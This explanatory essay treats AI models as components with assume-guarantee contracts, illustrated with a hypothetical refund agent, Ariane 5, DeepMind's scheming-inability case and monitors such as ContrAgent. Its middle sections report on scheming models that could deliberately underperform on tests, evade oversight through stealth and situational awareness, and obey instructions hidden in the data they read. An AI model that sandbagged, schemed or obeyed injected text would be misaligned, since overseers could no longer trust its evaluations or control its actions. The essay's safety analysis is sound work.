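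The function calculated a value related to horizontal velocity, and the program converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a number above 32,767. The value always fitted on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity about five times as fast, and the conversion failed about 37 seconds into the flight. The unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit, which ran the same software, had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

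The contract here would have assumed that the velocity value stays within the integer's range while the function runs, and guaranteed correct flight data. Ariane 4 satisfied this assumption, but Ariane 5 did not. The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this type of error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that failed, because they believed these variables were physically limited or had a large margin, and they wanted to save computing time. But they did not record this reasoning in the source code, and the project partners agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's specification.

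A written assumption of use would have given the Ariane 5 team a number to compare with the planned trajectory without reading the code, but someone would still have had to make the comparison. A test would have been more reliable because it does not depend on anyone noticing a line in a document. According to BTW Media's summary of the board's findings, tests of the rocket's electronics missed the fault because they used simulated readings in place of the real inertial units. Investigators reproduced the failure in simulation after the accident, so ground tests could have revealed the fault before launch.

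A supplier can write down only the assumptions it knows it is making. The board therefore recommended that engineers search the flight software for implicit assumptions about the values it receives, and check those assumptions against the restrictions on using the equipment.

### Modular safety cases

When each part comes with its own evidence and conditions, engineers can build a modular safety case, which consists of separate arguments that cite one another's claims. The argument for a brake system might cite the claim that its chip fails safely within 10 milliseconds, which the chip's module supports. The brake engineers then have to show that they fitted the watchdog and met the chip's other conditions. If the supplier brings out a new chip whose contract refines the old one, the engineers can replace the chip's module and leave the rest of the safety case unchanged.

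McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) sketch such a structure for AI in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. They use "upstream" for model developers' work on a model's general capabilities, and "downstream" for traditional safety engineering, which examines a product where people use it. Their safety case has four kinds of argument, which would apply to the refund agent roughly as follows.

| Argument | Subject | Example for the refund agent |
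|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | Risky capabilities and the safeguards against them | The provider's tests of how easily users can talk the model out of its instructions |
| Purpose-specific model | The model as prepared and tested for one task | How often the model, with the retailer's prompt and order data, requests refunds for people who are not entitled to them |
| System | Hazards of the whole deployment, and controls such as monitoring and human oversight | The limiter and the staff who review transcripts |
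| Ethics | Fairness, privacy and other principles, and the trade-offs among them | Whether the agent wrongly refuses some groups of customers more often than others |

The purpose-specific argument draws on the general-purpose one, but developers' current safety work does not supply much of what it needs. Their frameworks concentrate on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack, while the retailer needs to know how the model fails when it handles refunds. McDermid and colleagues would like upstream work to supply failure modes for downstream analysis, but AI research so far offers only general causes of failure, such as differences between training conditions and conditions of use.

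McDermid and colleagues suggest turning a general cause into specific failures by adapting HAZOP (hazard and operability studies), in which engineers go through a system with a list of prompts such as "omission", "commission", "too much" and "other than". For the refund agent, engineers would use these to identify a missing refund for a customer who is owed one, a refund to someone who is not, a refund of $400, and a refund on the wrong order. The retailer could then ask which of these become more likely when its customers write differently from the people in the provider's tests. McDermid and colleagues leave the adaptation to further research and do not work through a complete example of their safety case.

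### Where a model differs from a chip

An AI provider and an integrator divide the work much as a chip company and a carmaker do. McDermid and colleagues consider safety evaluations similar in concept to analyzing a safety element out of context. Some researchers want AI providers to publish something like a safety manual.

But the method is hard to apply even to simple parts. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a flat electric motor for cars, which one of them advised on. A carmaker might put a motor on each wheel, put one on the rear axle and one on each front wheel, or put motors only at the rear. The supplier has to analyse every arrangement, which is more work than analysing one actual design. A foundation model has far more possible uses than a motor, and no provider can list them all.

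A chip's failures are also much better understood than a language model's. Physical causes such as wear produce random failures at rates that engineers can predict, and Microchip gives these rates in failures per billion hours of operation. Engineers can then add a check for each known type of failure. The SPC574K72xx, for example, runs the same program on two processor cores, one slightly behind the other, and compares the results. Nobody has a comparable catalogue of failures for language models. An integrator that breaks a condition therefore cannot look up how much the failure rate rises, and a second copy of the model is a poor check because it tends to fail on the same tasks.

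Safety engineers could reply that ordinary software has never had such a catalogue either. Software does not wear out. Its faults are systematic, meaning they come from the design and recur under the same conditions. A backup with the same design has them too, as on Ariane 5. Under IEC 61508, engineers calculate failure rates only for hardware and rely on qualitative methods and judgement for systematic faults. Companies still certify software for cars and trains, largely on evidence of how carefully they developed and tested it. The lack of a list of failure modes therefore does not by itself rule out a safety manual for a model.

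But those qualitative methods depend on people being able to examine the design. The Ariane investigators could trace the accident to a single conversion, and a programmer could have corrected it. A provider usually cannot find the part of a model that causes a wrong refund, or change that part and be sure that nothing else has changed. Its one advantage over the maker of ordinary software is that it can run thousands of test conversations and count the failures. The resulting rate looks like a chip's failure rate, but it depends on which conversations the provider chose. A carmaker can compare the chip's 12-hour limit with the longest trip its vehicles make, but the retailer has no such figure for how far its customers' messages can differ from the provider's test messages before the measured rate stops applying.

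## What can a model provider guarantee?

A provider writing a safety manual for its model would first have to decide what to promise. The retailer would like a guarantee that the model behaves well whatever anyone does with it, but the provider may be willing to promise only that its servers will be running. Other guarantees fall between these extremes, and the stronger ones are harder to support with evidence.

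| Guarantee | Example for the refund agent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fact about the service | The same model version stays available for a year | The provider's control of its own servers |
| Measured failure rate | At most one improper refund request in 10,000 test conversations | A count of failures in tests |
| Missing capability | The model cannot deceive the staff who read transcripts | Tests that the model fails even when testers try to help it succeed |
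| Alignment | The model would not try to work against the retailer in any setting | Tests of behaviour and study of how the provider trained the model |

### Facts about the service

TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists such facts for Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released on 9 November. The model has an exact identifier, can take in up to a million tokens (short pieces of text) at once, and will stay available until at least 9 November 2027. The identifier matters because a test result applies to one version of a model. These facts also show an integrator what an upgrade would break. Fable 5.2 rejects any request that forces it to use a particular tool, so if the retailer's scaffold forces the model to look up the order before replying, the scaffold will get an error message, which the retailer would notice at once.

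Several providers also guarantee the format of the output. The retailer specifies a format, and the server blocks any token that would violate it. Every completed refund request then contains an order number and an amount, although the amount may be wrong.

Providers rarely promise more than this in their commercial terms. Some business plans include a minimum uptime and give the customer a credit if the provider misses it. But under standard terms, providers usually supply the model and its outputs "as is" and disclaim any warranty that the outputs are accurate. The same disclaimer covers failure rates, the absence of particular capabilities, and alignment, so the retailer usually cannot enforce a provider's published test results. Many providers do agree to defend business customers against copyright claims over outputs.

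### Measured failure rates

A good model may not fail in any of the provider's test conversations, but its failure rate is still unlikely to be zero. Suppose there are no failures in n conversations. If the true failure rate is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The provider can then look for the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

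When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, a provider that sees no failures in n trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because a model with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of sets of n trials.

After 10,000 conversations without a failure, the bound is 0.03%, or up to 300 failures in a million conversations. The refund contract promised at most one request above $100 in 10,000 conversations. To support that, the provider would need 30,000 conversations without a failure, or about 47,000 with one failure.

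These numbers are too optimistic if the trials are not independent. A provider might produce 10,000 conversations by running each of 100 scripts 100 times. If the outcome depends mostly on the script, the provider has closer to 100 independent trials, and the bound is nearer 3%. The bound also applies only to conversations that resemble the trials. If 1% of the retailer's million conversations are of a kind the provider never tested, the trials don't limit how many of those 10,000 conversations could fail.

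Providers publish many of their results in system cards, reports on the tests they ran before releasing a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 summarises its safety results largely by comparing them with those of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5. For example, the new model gave harmless responses slightly less often in single-message tests, mainly on questions about illegal substances. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses "marginal safety claim" for a claim that a system is at least as safe as another one, which developers make when they can't put a number on absolute safety. Such a comparison is useful to a retailer that already runs the older model and knows its record on refunds, but less useful to a new customer, who has no such record.

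The tested configuration may differ from the deployed one. Anthropic tested how Opus 5.5 behaves as an agent without the additional safeguards it applies in production. Integrators who get those safeguards will probably see fewer harmful actions than occurred in the tests, but may also see more blocked requests.

### Claims that a model lacks a capability

If a model cannot do something dangerous, no integrator has to prevent it. In its system card, Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) but not with novel ones (CB-2). It says the model still has several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying for CB-2 in an earlier model, and that these limit the model's ability to replace scarce human experts. On cyberattacks, Anthropic reports no indication that Opus 5.5 can develop novel offensive capabilities.

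This kind of evidence is one-sided because a single success refutes the claim, while a failure may only mean that the testers used poor prompts or too few tools. The threshold can also be unclear. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a commentary on a later system card, discusses an exercise in which teams worked on biological research scenarios with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2 but objects that Anthropic has not explained what result would have crossed the threshold.

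An integrator also has to know whether the model is incapable of a task or whether a safeguard is stopping it. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, recommends that companies report tests made before they add safeguards, which measure what the model could do at worst, and tests made afterwards, which measure whether the safeguards work. Both kinds matter for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable has additional safeguards that stop it performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A claim that the model lacks an ability would apply to both products, but a claim that Fable will not help with a task assumes that its safeguards are working.

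### Claims that a model is aligned

The strongest guarantee a provider could make is that its model is aligned. If a model had no harmful goals in any setting, an integrator could give it new tools or remove a reviewer without worrying that the model might exploit the change, though the model could still make mistakes.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives graded judgements rather than guarantees. For example, it judges unknown "severe pervasive misalignment" to be "very unlikely" in the models it covers. It also concedes that some forms of misalignment that appear only in certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. This possibility is especially relevant to an integrator, because its deployment may be a context that Anthropic never tried.

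The report assesses use inside Anthropic separately from use by customers. Anthropic judges catastrophic harm from misalignment less likely to come from external use. But if a model did attempt such harm, Anthropic considers most threats from internal use "likely" to be mitigated, and those from external use only "somewhat likely". Inside the company, Anthropic can monitor its models, isolate them from other systems and review the code they write, while customers have to arrange much of this themselves.

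### An attempt to reuse a provider's argument

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tried to use a provider's claim in an integrator's safety case. Their main purpose was to test a method for checking whether decision-makers understand the safety arguments they rely on. They invented a company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people in places such as car factories and laboratories. For 12 weeks, a team of four played the company's safety experts and the manager who had to make the decision.

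RobotCorp's chief executive wants a coding agent that uses Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write software for the company's robots. RobotCorp already has a safety case for human-written code, so the team looked for new dangers and focused on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals. The agent must not cause a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty over the products' lifetime.

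Google DeepMind had published an argument on this subject in 2025. It concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, and it made two claims in support:

- To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances, such as how people monitor it.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both abilities, since it performed poorly on tasks designed to test them.

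RobotCorp's team hoped to cite this argument in its own safety case, as a carmaker cites the safety module for a chip, but found that it could not.

One obstacle was that DeepMind's claim about stealth relies on oversight. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight of employees has stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging their company, so a model under comparable oversight would need comparable skill. It made this argument for models used inside Google, where it could assume such oversight existed. Google's oversight was therefore the contract's assumption, and a customer that buys the model does not get that oversight. For this reason, Barrett and colleagues suggest that DeepMind's "inability" argument, which should depend only on what the model cannot do, was really a control argument, which shows that the people and software around a model would stop it if it tried to cause harm.

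The level of harm did not match either. DeepMind's paper did not define "severe harm", and the team took it to mean losses above $1 billion. Under that reading, an incident that cost $500 million would not violate the guarantee, even though it would be 50 times RobotCorp's limit.

Finally, the argument had unanswered objections, some of which DeepMind itself had raised. A model that recognised the tests could deliberately perform badly on them. The deployed agent might also have tools and memory that make it stealthier than the model DeepMind tested.

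Stephen Barrett and Robin Bloomfield had already worked on *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026), an external review of DeepMind's argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, with little contact with DeepMind. They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and for releasing its tests. But they could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees, or whether the model under discussion included its tools and scaffold. They also could not establish whether DeepMind had used the argument to decide on a release or meant it only as research.

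The reviewers looked for cases in which people caused great harm without stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million, which is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold but 46 times RobotCorp's limit. These were accidents, so they do not show that a scheming employee could do the same undetected, but they do show that one bad change can get past ordinary controls. This weakens the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm.

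The reviewers found that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacks these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks them in deployment. They also questioned how long the conclusion would last. DeepMind expected it to cover the model's immediate successors within four months, but situational awareness makes a model more useful, so developers are working to increase it.

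### How RobotCorp's team responded

The team could not defend general use of Gemini throughout the company, so it narrowed the plan to a coding agent for product developers and added protections of its own. Physical limits on the robots would apply whatever the software did. Every code change would have to match an approved requirement, and two people would review any change that affected safety. If the model version, scaffold or permissions changed, the agent could only propose code until the company had tested it again. The team kept DeepMind's argument as extra support but expects to remove it.

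The new safety case aims to show that the chance of unacceptable harm from three months of use is below 1 in 10,000. Barrett and colleagues admit that they have no derivation for this number. Testing alone could not confirm it, because by the rule of three RobotCorp would need 30,000 three-month deployments without such harm, or 7,500 years of operation. RobotCorp would have to rely on an argument about its protections, and it has yet to gather the evidence for them. The team listed 18 objections to its case and resolved or replaced only one. In the end, the team asked the manager to decide whether to pay for further work on the controls, instead of whether to deploy the agent.

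The trial was a role-play about one argument, which DeepMind had not written for customers. It therefore can't establish how often this kind of reuse would fail. But RobotCorp's team had nothing better to use. Barrett and colleagues write that AI developers do not currently provide safety cases for their models as components, and they ask them to supply three documents:

- **Conditions of use.** This document would state the assumptions behind the provider's claim and what the integrator must do to satisfy them. The retailer might learn, for example, that the refund guarantee requires it to keep customers' text out of the system prompt.
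- **An analysis of failures.** This would describe how the model fails and how attackers or the model itself could cause harm, with information on how likely this is. The retailer could use it to decide which checks to put in its payment software.
- **Capability results for designing controls.** RobotCorp has to decide how clever a scheming agent its code reviewers must be able to catch. The provider's tests could help it choose, if the provider published them in a suitable form and tied them to an exact configuration.

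Barrett and colleagues would also welcome a true inability argument that makes no assumptions about oversight. They doubt such an argument will remain possible for the most capable models, and cite the stealth that OpenAI's agents showed when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. An alignment argument would be just as good for customers, but they don't know of one.

### Is safety a property of a model?

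Some researchers think providers should not expect to give such guarantees. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) argues that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer questions about a model's safety without specifying where and how people use it. Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful link. The email may only mention an urgent deadline. The harm is in the linked page, which the model never sees. To be sure of refusing every phishing request, a model would have to refuse to write emails at all, including ordinary marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather rely on defences where the attack takes place, such as email scanners.

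The refund agent has a similar problem. If a customer claims that a parcel arrived broken, the model cannot see the parcel, and an $80 refund may be correct or fraudulent. But Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse, and think their argument applies less strongly to accidents and to attacks that make a model disobey its instructions. Their essay is therefore a weaker objection to the promise that the model will respect a $100 limit, because the model has all the information it needs to keep that promise.

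*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) goes further and argues that safety exists only for the whole system of people, institutions and technology, and that without a context of use, a claim about a component's safety is "merely technical artifice". Its notion of safety is also stricter than a bound on a failure rate, because the system must avoid losses in every state that the safety analysis foresees.

In *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe agrees with many of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but thinks it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model itself, and at other times in the system or its surroundings. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, provide a way to tell these cases apart. They separate alignment, which often depends on context and people's preferences, from capability control, which sets hard limits on what a model may do even when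 someone tries to get around them. Their methods include restricting the training data and altering the trained model, which both change the model itself, and filtering during use, which does not.

The disagreement is partly about how many useful guarantees need no assumption. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful in any context and that providers should train models to refuse them. They first gave sexual images made without a person's consent as another example, then withdrew it because a model cannot determine whether the person consented. Many providers still prevent such images by having the model refuse all nudity. The guarantee then needs no assumption about consent, but legitimate users can no longer make nude images. Similarly, a model that never requested refunds would never request a wrong one, but the retailer would have no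 use for it.

A missing capability can help every integrator whose product does not need it, without this drawback. If a model could not carry out a cyberattack, neither the retailer nor RobotCorp would have to defend its systems against one by that model. As frontier models improve, providers can make fewer such claims about them. A retailer that needs a model only for refunds may therefore get a stronger guarantee by choosing a less capable one.

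## Which assumptions about a deployment can be checked?

Even with a less capable model, the retailer would have conditions to meet, because most guarantees about refunds depend on its prompt, its software or its staff. Writing those conditions down achieves little if nobody can tell whether they hold. An assumption is checkable if there are good answers to four questions:

- Who can observe the condition?
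- By what method?
- At what moment?
- How often does the method give the wrong answer?

Some conditions are easy to check. For example, if a contract requires the system prompt to have fewer than 2,000 words, the provider can count them on its own server before the model replies, and the count will almost never be wrong. A condition that the retailer's staff review refunds carefully is harder to check. The provider cannot observe the staff, the provider and the retailer have no agreed way to measure care, and the retailer may learn of a lapse only when it closes its accounts.

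A check made after the payment can protect only later conversations. Without any check, the violation is silent, and the retailer keeps relying on a guarantee that no longer applies.

### Four kinds of assumption

Every request to the provider contains the model name, settings, system prompt and list of tools, so the provider can check these automatically. But the system prompt comes with no record of who wrote each sentence, so the provider cannot reliably tell whether it includes text from a delivery note. Similarly, the tool list describes a refund tool but does not show whether a limiter restricts it.

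Some assumptions can be checked only by monitoring traffic over time, because one request rarely shows what an integrator uses the model for. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) gives the example of criminals who steal a business customer's credentials. Each of their requests may look normal, and Anthropic finds such theft hard to detect unless it can monitor traffic for abnormal behaviour.

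Some assumptions are visible only to the integrator. The retailer can find out whether a person reviews each refund and whether its customers are adults. The provider has to trust the retailer on both or ask for evidence.

Some assumptions can't be checked beforehand. When a customer reports a broken parcel, neither firm knows whether the customer is lying. The retailer may find out later, for instance by asking for the goods back.

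The table below applies the four questions to ten assumptions about the refund agent, listed in the order of the four kinds. The error rates depend on the retailer's own systems, so the last column instead shows when someone would discover a violation.

| Assumption | Observer | Method | Time of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the model version that the provider tested | Provider | Compare the model's identifier with the contract | Before the reply |
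| The system prompt has fewer than 2,000 words | Provider | Count the words | Before the reply |
| The agent's only tools are order lookup and refund | Provider | Compare the tool list with the contract | Before the reply |
| The retailer uses the model only for customer service | Provider | Classify a sample of conversations | Days or weeks later |
| Only the retailer's software uses its access key | Provider | Look for unusual volumes, times and locations | Hours or weeks later, or never if the thief imitates normal use |
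| Customers' text reaches the model only as customer messages | Retailer | Type a marked phrase into every form and search the system prompt for it | Before release, and after each software change if the retailer repeats the test |
| The limiter rejects refunds above $100 | Retailer | Request a refund of $101 | As above |
| A person approves every refund above $50 | Retailer | Compare the payment log with the approval log | The next day |
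| Customers are adults | Retailer | Check ages when customers open an account | At sign-up, or never if a child uses a parent's account |
| Customers tell the truth about their parcels | Nobody before payment | Inspect returned goods and look for repeated claims | Weeks later, or never |

The provider can check only the first three assumptions by itself and in time to prevent a wrong refund. The refund guarantee depends on customers' text staying out of the system prompt, which is for the retailer to check.

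### Rewriting vague conditions

Terms of use often contain conditions that nobody could test as written, such as "appropriate human oversight" of refunds. The approval condition in the table is a checkable version of this one, but staff could meet it by approving refunds without reading the requests.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a measurement of this problem. Claude Code is a programming agent that asks its user for permission before it runs a command, and users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the firm replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The share who refused was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came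 after 50 or more requests. A log would have shown human approval for the other 86.4% of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic used the study to justify replacing the requests with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer at work. But the fall during a session is a reason to worry about refund staff who approve hundreds of requests a day.

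A better version of the condition would test the reviewers with planted errors, as the retailer could also do with transcripts:

> A member of staff approves every refund above $50 before payment. Each month the retailer plants 100 improper requests among the real ones, spread across whole shifts, and staff reject at least 90.

This test has known error rates. If staff really catch 80% of improper requests, they have less than a 1% chance of passing in a given month. If they catch 95%, they have about a 1% chance of failing.

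The new condition also leaves things out, because the retailer can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of. A reviewer exercising "appropriate" oversight might notice that the agent is rude to customers with foreign names, or switch it off during a strange wave of claims. Staff may learn to recognise the planted requests. And the new condition permits reviewers to miss one improper request in ten, so the retailer has to allow for those misses in its safety case.

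A second vague condition might be that the retailer uses the model "only for legitimate customer service". A checkable version could require that the agent answer only people who have logged in and placed an order within the past year, and that at least 297 of 300 randomly chosen conversations each month concern the shop or its products. This version does not test whether a request is legitimate. A fraudster who falsely reports that a real parcel never arrived is logged in, has an order and talks about it, so the conversation passes. An honest person who received a faulty gift but has not ordered anything in the past year cannot use the agent.

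### Monitoring the surroundings during use

Checks before release cannot cover conditions that change afterwards. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, divide the work accordingly. The supplier verifies before release that the component meets its guarantee whenever the assumption holds. After release, a monitor watches the inputs and raises an alarm if the assumption fails. Together these give

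(A ⇒ G) ∧ (¬A ⇒ Alarm),

so that either the guarantee applies or somebody finds out that it doesn't.

One example is a program that calculates the distance travelled from a series of GPS readings. The assumption is that each reading occupies one line and consists of a time, a latitude and a longitude, with latitudes between −90 and 90, longitudes between −180 and 180, and times that never decrease. The monitor runs inside the program and checks the numbers returned by a standard input routine. That routine may discard details such as line breaks, so the monitor cannot check the assumption exactly as written.

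Sokolsky and colleagues therefore add another proof before release. Let M be the set of input sequences that the monitor accepts, allowing for everything the input routine hides. They model A and M as state machines and verify that

A ⊆ M.

Every alarm corresponds to a real violation, because any input that triggers one lies outside M and therefore outside A. However, inputs that are in M but not in A violate the assumption without triggering an alarm. Sokolsky and colleagues call the difference between M and A a semantic gap.

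Two versions of the program illustrate the gap. One reads the numbers one at a time, and the other reads a line at a time.

| Change to the input | Reads number by number | Reads line by line |
|---|---|---|
| A new sensor adds altitude to each reading | Wrong distance, probably with a stream of alarms | Correct distance, no alarm |
| The line breaks disappear | Correct distance, no alarm | Wrong distance, no alarm |

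In the top left cell, the program mistakes an altitude for a time and then a time for a latitude, which soon produces an impossible value. In the bottom right cell, the program reads only the first point and stops. Nothing it has read looks wrong, so the violation is silent. If the file ended with a count of its readings, the monitor could detect the loss.

The retailer could create the same gap in its own software. If its scaffold merges delivery notes into the system prompt before the monitor runs, the monitor cannot identify which words came from customers. The monitor has to examine the pieces before the scaffold merges them, or the scaffold has to label each piece with its origin.

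The proof works because a program can test exactly whether a latitude is in range. To decide whether a delivery note contains an instruction, the retailer needs a classifier, which makes mistakes, and it can only estimate how many. Suppose, as before, that customers' text corrupts the prompt in 2% of conversations. If a classifier catches 90% of these and passes them to staff before the model replies, only 0.2% of conversations remain outside A undetected. The bound on the rate of second refund requests then falls from 2.1% to about 0.3%.

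False alarms limit this approach when violations are rare. Suppose the classifier also flags 1% of sound conversations. If 2% of 10,000 conversations are corrupted, it raises 278 alarms, of which 180 are real. If only 0.1% are corrupted, it raises about 109 alarms, of which only nine are real, and staff might well start to ignore the alarms.

### Separating a failed assumption from a broken guarantee

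An alarm about a refund is more useful if it shows which firm has to fix the problem. ContrAgent, a monitor built by Xiao and colleagues, does this by sorting the facts in a record of tool calls by whether the agent or its environment determines them. The agent determines which tools it calls, with which arguments and how often, while the environment determines what the tools return, what users write and which permissions the agent has. An assumption may refer only to facts that the environment determines.

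ContrAgent turns each contract into two small state machines, one for the assumption and one for the guarantee, and updates both after every event. In the contract about authorised refunds, an error from the policy service breaks the assumption, and the retailer has to repair the service. A request above the authorised limit breaks the guarantee. At the end of a session, ContrAgent gives one verdict on the environment and another on the agent. When an assumption depends on something that happens later in the session, nobody can assign fault until the record is complete.

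Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent live on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and hotels. Company rules permit some of the tasks and forbid others. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the rules | 91% | 32% | none |
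| Rules in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| Another model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

When the agent ran on a weaker model, the share of forbidden tasks blocked by rules in the prompt fell to 45%. ContrAgent still blocked 98%, because its verdicts do not depend on the agent's model.

It did less well on recorded conversations, where it caught about 75% of 5,435 violations of the SOPBench rules. Reading the records more accurately would hardly have helped, and Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to rules that their contracts did not cover. For 19 of the 23 models, it raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of safe conversations.

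ContrAgent was also tested on replayed attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in emails and other data that the agent reads. ContrAgent blocked any action whose target, such as a recipient's address, came from this data and was not on a list of legitimate targets. Across 22 models, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 18% to 5.3%. The list came partly from the benchmark's own solutions, and a retailer would have to write one itself. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved no harmful tool call, for example because they only changed what the agent told the user.

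The retailer should check more than whether the right refund reached the right customer, because a model can complete a task correctly and still break the rules. In a further test, OpenAI's o4-mini broke the rules in 46% of the telephone-support tasks it completed correctly, by acting before it looked up the customer's data usage.

None of these results measures how accurately ContrAgent assigns a failure to the agent or to the environment, which the provider and the retailer would need to know to settle a dispute. ContrAgent also relies on the surrounding software to report events accurately. If the retailer's scaffold does not record that a customer wrote part of the system prompt, ContrAgent will attribute the failure to the model. Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent was developed from.

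### Declarations, audits and hardware attestation

A provider that cannot observe a condition can ask the retailer to declare that it holds. This takes almost no effort, but an honest retailer can be wrong. For example, the engineer who moves delivery notes into the system prompt may not know about the declaration that the legal department signed.

An auditor can inspect the software, the logs and the staff at work, but the findings describe the day of the visit. With one audit a year, a violation that begins at a random time and persists will go unnoticed for six months on average. Integrators may also refuse access. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) calls it unrealistic to require developers to open their agents to public audits, because system prompts and similar details are proprietary.

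They propose hardware attestation instead. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that even the machine's operator cannot alter, called a trusted execution environment. For the refund agent, the check would work as follows:

1. The retailer gives the provider the limiter's code, but not its system prompt.
2. The retailer runs the limiter in the isolated area, with the agent inside it, so that every request and reply passes through the limiter.
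3. The hardware computes a hash of the limiter's code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
4. For each reply, the hardware signs a document containing this fingerprint and another of the input and output.
5. The provider verifies the signature and compares the fingerprints with its own.

This would let the provider check, for each reply, a condition that otherwise only the retailer could observe. Jin and colleagues built such a system for agents with a safety filter, and it detected all 210 of their attempts to change the filter, the signed document or the reply. Running inside the isolated area made filtering and replies 25% to 38% slower. The machine cost only 19 cents an hour, though that was about 18 times as much as an ordinary one that could run the agent.

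Attestation proves that particular code ran, but that code may not work well. Llama Guard 3, one of the filters Jin and colleagues used, caught only 54% of unsafe content in their test. A dishonest developer can also study the public filter and find ways around it. The provider would have to trust the cloud company that runs the hardware, and attestation could not show whether the staff who approve refunds read the requests. If the limiter reads its limit from a settings file outside the attested program, attestation would not detect a typing error in that file.

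Similarly, the retailer usually has to trust the provider about which model produced a reply. *AI Identity* (2026) distinguishes attestation of an agent's code from SVIP, a technique for attesting that a specific model produced a specific output.

### When the provider may not look

Many business customers have agreements under which the provider deletes their prompts and the model's replies after processing them. The provider can still check each request as it arrives, but it can't search for patterns across requests. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, some attacks are visible only in such patterns, as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one works. Since June 2026, Anthropic has therefore required that prompts and replies be kept for 30 days for its most capable models.

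Some customers objected. Global Security Mag's *Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen restrict AI models over data security concerns* reports that Nvidia limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive work, and that Booz Allen barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for cybersecurity work on proprietary software. So a provider that insists on observing its customers may lose some of them.

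Anthropic and OpenAI have since designed systems in which software looks for patterns in content that their employees cannot read. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* explains that, in Anthropic's version, business customers store the data in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the data from time to time. If it finds a problem, the customer receives details and decides how to respond, while Anthropic receives an alert without the transcripts. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system in which OpenAI learns the type of activity and can act on it, but customers investigate using their own records.

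These systems target serious misuse such as cyberattacks. If providers extended them to conditions of use, the firm that broke a condition would often be the one with access to the evidence. A retailer that receives an alert about its own system prompt can investigate, but the provider would have to accept its explanation or ask for the transcripts. According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's system also does not automatically cover uploaded files, batch results or sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, written before Anthropic's system became available, notes that neither company had published an independent audit of its design or its criteria for unsafe activity.

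Existing zero-retention agreements still apply to Anthropic's less capable models. A retailer that chooses such a model because it lacks dangerous abilities may therefore also get a provider that cannot check any condition that becomes visible only over time.

### Are the most important assumptions the least checkable?

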